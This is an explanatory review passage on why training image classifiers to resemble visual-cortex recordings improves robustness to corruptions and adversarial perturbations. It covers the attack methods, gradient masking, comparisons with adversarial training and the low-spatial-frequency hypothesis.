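# Why training on clean examples can improve performance on corrupted and adversarial inputs

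## The puzzle and the terms needed to follow it

In image classification, robustness is a model's ability to keep classifying correctly when an image changes in ways that leave the object recognisable. Neural networks that classify ordinary photographs very well tend to be much less robust than people. Fog, sensor noise or heavy compression lowers their accuracy, and an attacker who knows the network can usually change its answer with an alteration too faint for a person to notice.

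The usual way to make a network robust is to train it on damaged images. Some methods improve robustness while keeping the training images clean, and change only the objective, the quantity that training minimises. The best-studied of these is neural-data regularisation, which adds a term to the objective that pushes the network's internal responses towards the recorded or predicted responses of visual cortex (in mice, monkeys or people) to the same images. The network then performs better under noise and attacks that were absent from training. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) reported this effect with mouse recordings and said the most important open question was which aspect of the brain's representation produces it. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026)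 still describe the mechanism as poorly understood.

The result is odd because ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss over the training images, and that average doesn't include slightly altered versions of them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) observes that models trained this way often fail on adversarial inputs. Higher accuracy alone has not solved the problem either. Between AlexNet (2012) and the later ResNet-50, error on clean photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection with 1,000 classes, fell from 43.5% to 23.9%. Yet *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) found that the extra error added by corruptions had barely changed.

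*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists robustness to unexpected and adversarial inputs as one of three technical safety problems, along with specifying what a system should do and verifying that it does it. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) mentions a minimally altered stop sign that a car's vision system reads as a 200 km/h speed limit. If researchers knew which property of brain-like representations protects a network, engineers could train for that property without brain recordings, as Li and colleagues pointed out in 2019.

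### What counts as clean training

A clean-data objective is a training loss that uses only undistorted inputs. It can also use information beyond the usual labels, such as brain recordings or finer labels (a dog's breed, for example, when the task requires only the label "dog"), because these add information about clean images without changing them. Ordinary crops and mirror images do not count as distortions; Hendrycks and Dietterich allow them in their benchmark.

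Two experiments do not strictly use clean-data objectives, but they help test why brain data is beneficial. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (2023), Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues put a fixed blurring layer in front of a network. The stored training images were clean, but the trainable part of the network received only blurred ones. Shao and colleagues replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with partly scrambled versions. Each experiment imposes a property that might explain the benefit of brain data. If that property is what matters, imposing it should reproduce the benefit.

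### Corruptions, perturbations and how to measure them

A common corruption is a distortion, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that is not aimed at a particular model. The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to ImageNet's validation images. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Researchers are supposed to keep these corruptions out of training because the tests are meant to measure how a network handles new distortions.

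An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses to make a particular model err. Given an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximizes the model's loss on x + δ while keeping the size of δ within a limit ε. Corruption benchmarks measure average performance over many distortions, while adversarial tests measure worst-case performance within a small neighbourhood of each image, so a method that improves one may not improve the other.

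The size of δ depends on the choice of norm. Suppose an attacker brightens one pixel of a two-pixel image by 3 units and the other by 4. The L2 norm is the straight-line length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change, 4. Brightening the first pixel by a fourth unit would stay within an L∞ budget of 4 but exceed an L2 budget of 5. The two norms differ much more in real images. A colour image in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The customary L∞ budget is 8/255. Changing every number by that much produces an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the customary L2 budget of 0.5.

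Robustness studies report two main quantities. The minimum perturbation size of an image is the norm of the smallest change found that flips the model's answer. Studies report its mean or median over many images, and a larger value means a more robust model. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may use any perturbation no larger than a fixed budget. Suppose five correctly classified images have minimum sizes of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 (in units of 1/255). At a budget of 4, robust accuracy is 40%, because the model still classifies only the last two images correctly.

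The median can rise without any change in robust accuracy. If a new training method raised the first three sizes to 2, 4 and 6, the median would go from 3 to 5, while robust accuracy at a budget of 8 would stay at 20%. This matters for neural-data regularisation because its gains are mostly well below 8/255 and would barely show on the usual leaderboard.

### Attacks and false robustness

An attack can show that an adversarial perturbation of a given size exists, but if it finds none, the attack may have been too weak. The smallest perturbation an attack finds is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

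Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the workhorse. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to make the model's answer worse. Each pixel takes a small step in that direction. If the result leaves the permitted neighbourhood of the original image, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest permitted point (the projection), and then the cycle repeats. In symbols, with α the step size and Π the projection,

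x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ].

The decision-based boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues starts with an image that the model already misclassifies, often pure noise, and moves it towards the original. At each step it tries a random sideways move and then a small move closer to the original, and it keeps the result only if the model still misclassifies it. The attack follows the boundary between right and wrong answers until it can get no closer, and the remaining distance is an estimate of the minimum perturbation size. It uses only the model's final answer. A later variant, which appears in both the 2019 and the 2023 work on mouse data, uses gradients of the difference between the model's two highest class scores to estimate the local shape of the boundary. This makes the attack faster and the perturbations smaller, but it requires access to the model's gradients.

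That independence is useful because of gradient masking, in which a defence's gradients no longer point towards the nearest adversarial examples. The loss surface may have become jagged or flat, or the model may add randomness to its gradients that obscures them. PGD then fails, and the model looks robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that this failure does not mean there are fewer adversarial perturbations to find. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Their adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and one in part. They also listed warning signs, including one-step attacks beating iterative ones, attacks without gradients beating attacks with them, and a much larger budget failing to bring much more success.

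*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem persists. It studied a classifier that combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and needs no adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, the classifier kept about 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 11% when the team averaged gradients over the model's randomness and built their perturbations on a copy of the model with a smoother voting rule.

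Any claim that clean training improves adversarial robustness has to be judged against that record. Claims about corruptions are safer in this respect because corruption benchmarks don't use the model's gradients, so obscured gradients can't inflate the results.

### Adversarial training, the standard of comparison

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the algorithm runs an attack such as PGD against the current network and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a nested problem, minimising over the weights the average of the largest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause:

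min over θ of E[ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Their CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. According to Zhang and colleagues, attacks have eventually broken all other empirical defences, meaning those without a mathematical guarantee.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks progress with AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence. In a survey of its 186 adversarially trained models, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives these as the most robust entries:

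| Test | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may lag behind the best unpublished or unsubmitted work. Bunzel finds that the robust models lose an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, depending on the test, compared with conventionally trained networks of the same or a similar design. Robustness also takes a great deal of computation to achieve, and protection against one norm carries over only partly to others.

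Neural-data regularisation falls far below this level. In the 2019 mouse experiment, the regularised model's median minimum perturbation was 0.0034 in the L∞ norm, compared with 0.029 for an adversarially trained model. The puzzle is why an objective that doesn't involve attacks produces even a modest gain in robustness.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) looks like an exception. It reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with no adversarial examples in training. This figure is not comparable with the 75.28% in the table, because the model starts from random internal states and the team tested it with a version of AutoAttack for randomised models. Most of the effect also comes from the architecture, a network of coupled oscillators, which reached 64.98% alone. The same pretraining objective gave a standard ResNet almost no robustness.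 The team ran several checks for gradient masking, but randomised defences have a poor history, and attacks by outside groups would be a better test.

### Spatial frequency and representational similarity

Attempts to explain the gain often use two further ideas, spatial frequency and the Fourier transform. Spatial frequency is how fast brightness varies across an image. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own spacing, orientation, strength and position (its phase). Low frequencies are widely spaced stripes that carry the coarse layout, such as a dark animal against a pale wall, while high frequencies are narrow stripes that carry detail such as fur. Frequency is usually measured in cycles per image. A picture 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles across its width, since each cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel. Blurring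 an image weakens its high frequencies. Shao and colleagues' scrambled images keep the phases of the waves in a chosen frequency band and shuffle the rest, which destroys the recognisable structure outside that band.

The same transform works on an adversarial perturbation. An attacker who can change the input only by a limited amount should concentrate the change in the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive. The distribution of the perturbation's power over frequencies therefore estimates the model's frequency reliance, or how much its decisions depend on each frequency band.

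Representational similarity describes how a system arranges a set of images relative to one another. For example, two neurons might respond to a cat with strengths 6 and 5, to a dog with 5 and 6, and to a truck with 1 and 1. Subtracting the average response, (4, 4), leaves (2, 1) for the cat, (1, 2) for the dog and (−3, −3) for the truck. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine is 0.8 for the cat and dog, and about −0.95 for the truck with either animal.

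Those three numbers are the representational similarity of the set. A network layer with 500 units also yields three numbers for the same three images, so we can compare the layer with the brain without matching units to neurons. Li and colleagues computed these similarities for 5,000 images and trained on the loss L = L_task + α·L_similarity. L_similarity grows as the network's similarities depart from the mouse's, and α sets its weight.

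### The five explanations

The explanation with the longest experimental record is that brain-like training makes a network rely on low spatial frequencies, which small perturbations and noise disturb less. A second is that clean training may already push the decision boundary away from the training images, with the objective affecting which kind of distance training maximises. This explanation comes from the theory of implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the data. A third concerns features, the functions of the input that a model uses as evidence for a class. On this account, networks are fragile when they blend several features into one and more robust when an extra signal, such as finer labels, makes them learn each separately. Others attribute the benefit to representational geometry, the whole pattern of similarities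 among images. Shao and colleagues turn to this explanation after finding that frequency alone explains little. Finally, the benefit may not come from the brain data. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) reports comparable robustness from a penalty that uses similarities between the images' raw pixels.

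## What happens when networks are trained to resemble visual cortex

All five explanations have to account for the same few experiments. Researchers have trained networks to resemble the visual cortex of mice, monkeys and people, and nearly every team has reported some gain in robustness. But the gains vary widely, and the teams disagree about which distortions the networks handle better. Most of the later work builds on the 2019 mouse study.

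### From mouse recordings to a training target

In 2019 Li and colleagues showed 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs, for half a second at a time, to awake mice that could run on a treadmill. The mice saw 100 of the photographs ten times and the other 5,000 once. A two-photon microscope, which detects active neurons by their fluorescence, recorded about 8,000 neurons at once in primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of cortex to process signals from the eyes.

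A single showing of a picture gives a poor measurement of a neuron's response, because the response varies from one showing to the next and also depends on where the animal is looking and how fast it is running. The team therefore used the 100 repeated photographs to estimate each neuron's reliability, and weighted each neuron by its ratio of signal to noise. For example, if a neuron's average response varies by 2 units from picture to picture, and its response to a single picture varies by 4 units between showings, its weight is 0.5.

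The researchers also trained a small three-layer network to predict each neuron's response from the picture, the animal's pupil position and size, and its running speed. They then used the predictions in place of the recordings. The predictions contain no random variation, and the model can separate the effect of the picture from that of the animal's movements. For photographs shown ten times, similarities computed from single viewings had a correlation of 0.39 with those computed from all ten viewings, while similarities from the predictive model reached 0.73.

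The pattern of similarities was fairly stable across animals and days, so it seems to be a property of mouse V1 rather than of one particular mouse. Averaging over eight recordings gave a 5,000 by 5,000 table of target similarities. The network learns from another artificial neural network that models the mouse's cortex.

### The similarity loss

For any two of the mouse photographs, the network in training has a similarity of its own, the cosine between its centred responses in some layer. The penalty compares this with the mouse's value:

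L_similarity = [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]².

The function arctanh (the inverse hyperbolic tangent) stretches the scale near −1 and 1. Suppose the network's similarity for a pair of pictures is 0.6 and the mouse's is 0.2. Their arctanh values are 0.693 and 0.203, and squaring the difference of 0.490 gives a penalty of about 0.24. With similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the gap is again 0.4, but the penalty rises to 0.85. The penalty for a given gap is therefore larger when the network or the mouse represents the two pictures almost identically.

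The total loss is L_task + α·L_similarity, and the main experiments set α to 20. If every pair were off by as much as the first example, the similarity term would add 4.8 to the loss. A ten-class classifier that guesses at random has a task loss of 2.3, so the similarity term is a strong constraint.

Because it isn't obvious which layer of an artificial network corresponds to V1, the team computed similarities at five layers of a ResNet18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50), with the weight on each layer's similarities learned during training. Nearly all the weight ended up on a single layer, most often the fifth of the network's 18. So the mouse data directly affect the early part of the network, and affect the later part only through it.

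In each training step, the network classifies a batch of CIFAR-10 images, then processes pairs of the photographs shown to the mice, and both losses adjust the same weights. The network never receives brain data for the CIFAR-10 images, so any benefit must transfer from the other photographs. Processing the pairs roughly doubles the training time.

Li and colleagues had reason to expect protection against adversarial attacks. An adversarial image looks the same as the original to an observer, so the two probably produce similar activity in the cortex, and a network with a cortex-like representation should treat them alike. But this argument doesn't identify how training would produce that protection, since the target table contains only clean photographs and the loss never compares a photograph with an altered copy of itself.

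### What the mouse data added

The clearest gain was under Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by an independent random amount. At the highest noise level, the mouse-regularised network classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network without the penalty. It lost a little accuracy on clean images. A ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern, and robustness to noise rose steadily with α.

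Two controls also improved performance under noise, though by less. One used a shuffled version of the mouse table. The other took its target similarities from the layer of VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet, that earlier work had found to match V1 best. Similarities computed from the raw recordings, without the predictive model, gave a smaller improvement than the denoised ones. The team attributed this to the variability of single responses.

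The adversarial results follow the same order. These are median minimum perturbation sizes over 1,000 test images, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

| Source of the target similarities | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG19 features | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse table | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1, denoised | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse data raised the L∞ figure by 36% over ordinary training. More than half of that rise also appears with the shuffled table, which assigns the similarities to the wrong pairs of images. Compared with the shuffled table, the mouse's actual similarities add 13% in the L∞ norm and 18% in the L2 norm. Any explanation of why brain-like representations help has to account for this smaller difference separately from the general effect of a similarity penalty.

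Li and colleagues found a larger effect in a second test in 2023. They attacked a mouse-regularised ResNet18 with the gradient-based boundary attack and obtained a mean minimum perturbation of 3.09/255, which is 2.3 times the 1.34/255 for an ordinary network. In the same units, the 2019 medians are 0.87 and 0.64, a factor of 1.4. The absolute figures are not directly comparable, because the attacks differ and the team had improved its predictive model after the first experiments. It is still hard to say how much protection the method gives when the results differ this much.

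### Predicting monkey V1 as a second task

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, replaced the similarity penalty with a second task. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques that viewed about 24,000 photographs. As in the mouse study, they trained a model on the recordings to predict neural responses. This time they predicted responses to the classification images themselves, which were the 100,000 training images of Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class version of ImageNet with images 64 pixels wide). They then trained a VGG-19 network to predict both the label and the model's predicted V1 response for each image.

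The two tasks shared the layers up to a point about a third of the way through the network. From there, one branch went on to classify the image and a simple readout predicted the neurons. Training also had to decide how much each task should count:

L = L_class/σ_c² + L_neural/(2σ_n²) + log σ_c + log σ_n.

Here σ_c and σ_n are numbers that training adjusts along with the weights. Raising σ_n reduces the influence of the neural task. The logarithms increase the loss as σ_c and σ_n grow. Without them, training could shrink the loss by making both numbers very large, and the network would learn nothing.

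One control in this study showed that responses to clean images can carry enough information to pass robustness from one network to another. The team first trained a network on a mixture of clean images and images with the 14 types of corruption in their test set, which made its lower layers robust. They froze those layers, fitted a readout that predicted V1 responses from them, and recorded the readout's outputs for clean images only. They then trained a new network to classify clean images and reproduce those outputs. It became nearly as robust as the network trained on the corruptions. The experiment does not show whether real V1 responses carry the same information.

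The network trained with the monkey data did better than an ordinarily trained network on 9 of the 14 corruptions. It improved on noise, blur and digital distortions such as compression, but not on weather effects such as snow and fog. Shuffling the responses across images removed the benefit entirely, whereas the shuffled control in the mouse study kept part of it.

Safarani and colleagues also varied the amount of neural data in each training step. The networks that predicted V1 better were more robust, even in a regression that controlled for accuracy on clean images. The coefficient for V1 prediction was 54.72 with real data and 0.26 with shuffled data. Because the networks also differed in how much neural training they had received, this correlation can't show that resemblance to V1 caused the robustness.

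To find out what the shared layers had learned, the team searched for images that would reproduce a layer's response to a noisy photograph using a limited amount of contrast. The limit forces the search to put contrast where it affects the layer most. Images made for the ordinary network had more contrast in the noise, while those made for the monkey-trained network had more in edges and object outlines. The monkey-trained network's images also concentrated contrast in the parts of a scene where DeepGaze II, a model of human gaze, predicts people will look. A control suggested that a simple change in frequency sensitivity could not account for all of this. The network trained on corruptions placed less emphasis on those regions. The team notes that it and the monkey-trained network may therefore be robust for different reasons, but stresses that the evidence is correlational.

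Safarani and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, but Li and colleagues did in 2023. Training a VGG19 with the monkey data raised the mean minimum perturbation from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255, or by 37%. This relative gain was much smaller than the mouse-trained network's, although a monkey's visual system is much closer to a person's. The comparison suggests that robustness doesn't simply increase with how sophisticated the animal's vision is. It doesn't show that mouse data are better, because the two experiments used different networks and images.

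### How closely should a network match the recordings?

The teams disagree about how closely a network should match the cortex. The 2019 mouse study argued for matching the similarities between images because a readout is too loose a test. A readout can undo many kinds of linear transformation, so a network may predict the neurons well even if it arranges the images quite differently from the cortex.

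In *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs Using a Deep CCA Neural Data Regularizer*, Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022) argued against matching similarities because it forces a whole layer to resemble a small sample of neurons. Each session in the monkey data they used covered only about 100 neurons, which respond to a small part of the visual field. They also objected that the method gives unreliable neurons as much influence as reliable ones, although this does not apply to the mouse study, which weighted each neuron.

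Their alternative starts from canonical correlation analysis. This method takes the network's responses to an image, x, and the neurons' responses, y, and looks for weights a and b that maximise the correlation between the weighted sums aᵀx and bᵀy across all images. It then looks for further pairs of sums, up to ten in total here. Irrelevant units and noisy neurons can receive weights near zero. The "deep" version first passes x and y through separate small networks, which allows for nonlinear relationships. The total loss weights the correlation term by λ and the classification term by 1 − λ.

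Pirlot and colleagues applied this to CORnet-Z, a very small network whose four stages correspond to four areas of visual cortex, and trained it on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on clean images rose from 47.4% to 52.3%. Training with shuffled recordings came within 0.4 percentage points of that result, so the gain in clean accuracy depends little on which picture produced which response. In the larger ResNet-50, the best setting raised accuracy only from 68.14% to 68.61%, and stronger regularisation lowered accuracy.

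The network trained on real recordings was more robust to adversarial attacks of moderate strength than the one trained on shuffled data. The two had nearly the same clean accuracy, so the comparison is fair. Its advantage over ordinary training disappeared under strong attacks. The only attack used was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, so these results are weak evidence about the smallest perturbation that would fool the network.

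Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, ran the most careful statistical test of corruption robustness in this group. They again used CORnet-Z and CIFAR-100, but matched three of the network's stages to recordings from V1, V4 (an intermediate area) and inferior temporal cortex (IT, a late area important for recognising objects). They trained each version ten times, compared runs that started from identical weights, and corrected for testing 19 corruptions at once.

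After that correction, deep canonical correlation applied to all three areas gave no significant gain on any corruption. Applied to IT alone, it helped with pixelation and JPEG compression. The team then tried two penalties from self-supervised learning, in which networks learn without labels. VICReg makes the network's representation of an image similar to the brain's, while keeping different images spread out and discouraging redundant features. It produced significant gains for contrast, saturation, fog and frost. InfoNCE makes the network's response to an image more similar to the brain's response to that image than to the brain's responses to other images. It helped only with contrast.

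Safarani and colleagues found no benefit for weather corruptions, the group that includes fog and frost. Their network did improve under noise, where none of the three penalties helped significantly. The corruptions that monkey data helps with therefore depend on the network, the penalty and the quality of the neural signal. Jain and colleagues trained directly on the recordings and propose adding a predictive model, which would fit the mouse study, where raw responses gave weaker results. Jain and colleagues' network is also so small that it classifies only about 45% of clean images correctly, and larger networks may behave differently.

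In the shuffling experiment with deep canonical correlation, networks trained with shuffled recordings were less robust to every corruption than networks trained with correctly paired ones. But the correctly paired recordings did not improve on ordinary training, so the gap must come largely from harm done by the shuffled data. To show that real recordings help, a network trained with them must outperform both one trained with shuffled recordings and one trained without any.

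### Later areas of the visual system

V1 neurons respond mainly to local features such as edges, and their responses change when an image shifts slightly. Areas further along the visual pathway respond more consistently to an object as its position or size changes, so they might be better training targets.

In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2023), Dapello, Kar and colleagues tested this with recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of six macaques. The more closely a network's late layers resembled IT, the more robust the network was to adversarial attacks and the more its behaviour resembled that of people. The improvement did not extend to kinds of object missing from the recordings. According to Jain and colleagues, the network had already trained on ImageNet, and the monkeys saw artificially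 generated pictures of single objects from ten categories.

In the mouse study, by contrast, the benefit carried over from ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10 images without any matching of categories. One plausible reason is that V1 responds to edges and local patterns, which occur in every photograph, while an IT recording mainly carries information about the objects shown. If so, "brain-like" training may work differently at different depths of the network.

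*Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) provides the most systematic comparison of visual areas. It uses human brain scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of high-resolution functional MRI scans, which measure changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity. The main analysis relies on one volunteer who viewed 9,841 different photographs, most of them three times.

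The team chose seven regions, from V1, V2 and V4 to the temporal-occipital region (TO), and trained a separate ResNet18 to predict each region's activity from a photograph. For each region, they then trained a new ResNet18 to classify 50 ImageNet categories and, through an extra output layer, to reproduce the predicted activity for the same image. They also trained four comparison networks. One had no brain signal, and one was trained to reproduce the output of an untrained predictor. The other two were given the trained predictors' output for V1 or TO, but paired with the wrong images.

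All seven brain-guided networks withstood PGD better than the four comparison networks. Guidance from V1 and V2 gave similar, modest gains. V4 gave larger gains, three later regions gave still larger ones, and TO gave the largest. The order was the same under four other attacks, on CIFAR-100, where the gains were smaller, and when the team reused the networks' features to caption images. Recordings from three more volunteers produced a similar ranking.

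Shao and colleagues lean towards the view that the human visual system builds up robustness step by step, but they also note another possible explanation for the top of the ranking. TO had the cleanest signal of the seven regions, and its predictor was the most accurate. The mouse study had already shown that a cleaner target gives a larger gain within the same brain area, so data quality could explain part of the order. TO is also better known for responding to motion than for recognising objects. Functional MRI is too slow to separate the first wave of activity in V1 from later feedback, so even the V1 result may partly reflect the influence of higher areas.

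The scores are also relative. Each is a network's accuracy under attack divided by its accuracy on clean images. A network that falls from 80% to 40% scores 0.50, while one that falls from 70% to 38% scores 0.54 despite classifying fewer attacked images correctly. Relative scores are reasonable for ranking regions but make it hard to compare the gains with those of other methods.

The predictors used as teachers may be fragile. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* tested networks that predict activity in high-level visual regions, trained on the same public brain scans as the teachers. They were accurate on new images, but perturbations of 3/255, too small for people to see, often changed their predictions dramatically. If the predictors of Shao and colleagues are similarly fragile, their students became more robust than ordinary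 networks by imitating teachers that are not robust. This is possible because the students imitate the teachers only on clean images, where the fragility does not show. But it would count against the simple explanation that the students copy the brain's stability under small changes, since a fragile predictor would not pass that stability on.

Comparisons among existing models give less support to the idea that resembling human vision makes networks robust. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found only a weak overall correlation between models' alignment with human vision and their robustness to AutoAttack. This doesn't contradict the training experiments, because existing models differ in many ways besides alignment, but it makes it unlikely that more brain-like networks are more robust as a general rule.

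All the networks regularised in these robustness experiments are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. The results may not carry over to transformers, which combine information from distant parts of an image in much earlier layers. Jain and colleagues cite a study by Kietzmann and colleagues that trained networks on millisecond-by-millisecond recordings of human brain activity from magnetoencephalography (MEG), but that study aimed to compare how well different network designs capture the timing of brain responses.

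### How large the effect is

The gains look small compared with those from adversarial training. The adversarially trained model that Li and colleagues used for comparison in 2019 had a median of 0.029, about eight and a half times the mouse-regularised network's. The mouse data closed roughly 3% of the gap between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. This percentage is only a rough guide, because the adversarially trained model was not a matched copy of the others.

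The later figure of 3.09/255, or about 0.012, is more favourable, at around two-fifths of the adversarially trained model's value. However, it is a mean from a different attack, and the usual test budget of 8/255 is three standard deviations above it, so an attack at that budget would succeed on nearly every image.

Li and colleagues defended the smaller number by arguing that their method improved both the L∞ and L2 results without training on either, whereas adversarial training favours the norm used in training. The supplement adds a test with seven attacks and four norms, but describes its results inconsistently. The text reports gains in L1 (the sum of all the changes), L2 and L∞, and none in L0 (the number of changed values), while the figure caption lists L0, L1 and L∞. The two agree only on L1 and L∞, so a broad improvement is plausible but not securely documented.

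Training networks to resemble visual cortex may also improve robustness only up to a point. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) found that neurons in the primate visual system are about as susceptible to adversarial perturbations as the units of adversarially trained networks. People may be more robust than their individual neurons, because perception draws on many neurons and repeated glances. But there is no obvious reason why a network trained to copy the responses of recorded neurons would be much more robust than an adversarially trained one.

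The results compare more favorably on common corruptions. An increase in accuracy from 20% to 50% under heavy noise is large, and the network that Safarani and colleagues trained with monkey data often performed nearly as well as one whose lower layers had been trained directly on the corruptions.

### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Safarani and colleagues and Jain and colleagues tested only corruptions, so gradient masking can't have affected their results. The adversarial claims depend on the attacks:

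| Study | Attacks | Evidence against gradient masking |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2019 | PGD and a gradient-based boundary attack; seven attacks in the follow-up | Wide search over attack settings; comparison of norms |
| Pirlot and colleagues, 2022 | FGSM | None |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | Gradient-based boundary attack | Comparison with many standard attacks |
| Shao and colleagues, 2024 | PGD, FGSM and its L2 version, DeepFool, AutoAttack | A gradient-free attack within AutoAttack; examples transferred from another network |

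The 2019 study argued that masking was unlikely because attacks in the L0 norm worked equally well on all its networks. If the penalty had only hidden the gradients, those attacks should have been less effective too. The argument is reasonable but indirect, and the text and caption disagree, so it is uncertain whether L0 was the norm that showed no gain. All seven attacks in the follow-up also use gradients. The extensive search over step sizes and iteration counts is better evidence, since a badly tuned attack is the most common cause of a false gain, but it can't replace an attack that needs no gradients.

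Of these studies, the fMRI study has the strongest checks for masked gradients. It used AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, a method that randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that work, using only the model's outputs. Shao and colleagues also built adversarial images on an ordinary network and tested them on the others. The brain-guided networks resisted these images better than the comparison networks did. Masked gradients cannot explain that result, because the attack never used those networks' gradients.

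A network can pass AutoAttack and still be vulnerable, as the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence was. That defence used random noise and a voting rule, which made an attacker's gradients more likely to be unreliable. A brain-regularised network has neither, and Shao and colleagues removed the extra output layer before their attacks, which left an ordinary ResNet18 with unusual weights. But training alone can still make a loss surface so flat that gradients become uninformative, and the brain-guided networks do have smoother surfaces than ordinary ones, so an attack tailored to these networks would be worth running.

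## The view that robustness comes from relying on low spatial frequencies

In 2023 Li and colleagues proposed that training on mouse or monkey brain data makes networks more robust partly because the networks acquire the cortex's bias toward low spatial frequencies. This explanation can be tested on any network, and the team tested it on about thirty, most of which used no brain data.

### Why low frequencies should be harder to attack

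Natural photographs differ from one another mostly at low frequencies. Their coarse layouts differ by large amounts over many pixels, while differences in fine detail are much smaller. Li and colleagues reason that an image is therefore farthest from the boundary between classes along low-frequency directions. An attacker has to change the image a lot to cross the boundary in those directions, so a network that mainly uses low frequencies should be harder to fool.

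Suppose a low-frequency feature averages 10 for cats and −10 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 5 within each class, and a high-frequency feature averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The features are equally informative, since splitting either one at zero classifies 97.7% of the animals correctly, because zero is two standard deviations from each average. But an attacker can make a typical cat look like a dog by moving the high-frequency feature 1 unit, whereas doing so with the low-frequency feature takes 10.

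Nothing in ordinary training favors the safer feature. If the two features vary independently within each class, the most accurate classifier uses both and weights each by its average divided by its variance. The weights are 10/25 = 0.4 for the low-frequency feature and 1/0.25 = 4 for the high-frequency one. A typical cat then has a score of 0.4 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 8, and the shortest change that brings the score to zero has a length of 8/√(0.4² + 4²), or about 2. Adding the high-frequency feature therefore raises accuracy by two percentage points, to 99.8%, but reduces the length of the change an attacker needs from 10 to about 2. About 99% of the power of that change is in the high-frequency feature, which is why the frequencies in a perturbation show which features a network relies on.

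*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) contains a more general version of this argument. A classifier's boundary can tilt along any direction in which the data hardly vary. The tilt leaves accuracy almost unchanged, since few images move to the wrong side, but it can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to the images.

Low frequencies protect a network only if the classes, and not just the images, are far apart at those frequencies. High variance among images does not guarantee this. Overall brightness, for example, varies a lot among photographs but carries little information about whether a photograph shows a cat, so the average cat photograph and the average dog photograph may be similar in brightness.

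### Why ordinary networks use high frequencies

The explanation also requires ordinary networks to rely on high frequencies. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) showed this with a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They split test images into low- and high-frequency parts and tested the network on each. For some images, the network misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost identical to the original, but correctly classified the high-frequency part, in which a person can barely see anything.

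If removing an image's high frequencies changes the network's answer, the low-frequency copy is an adversarial example at a known distance from the original. The network cannot be both correct on the original and robust to changes of that size.

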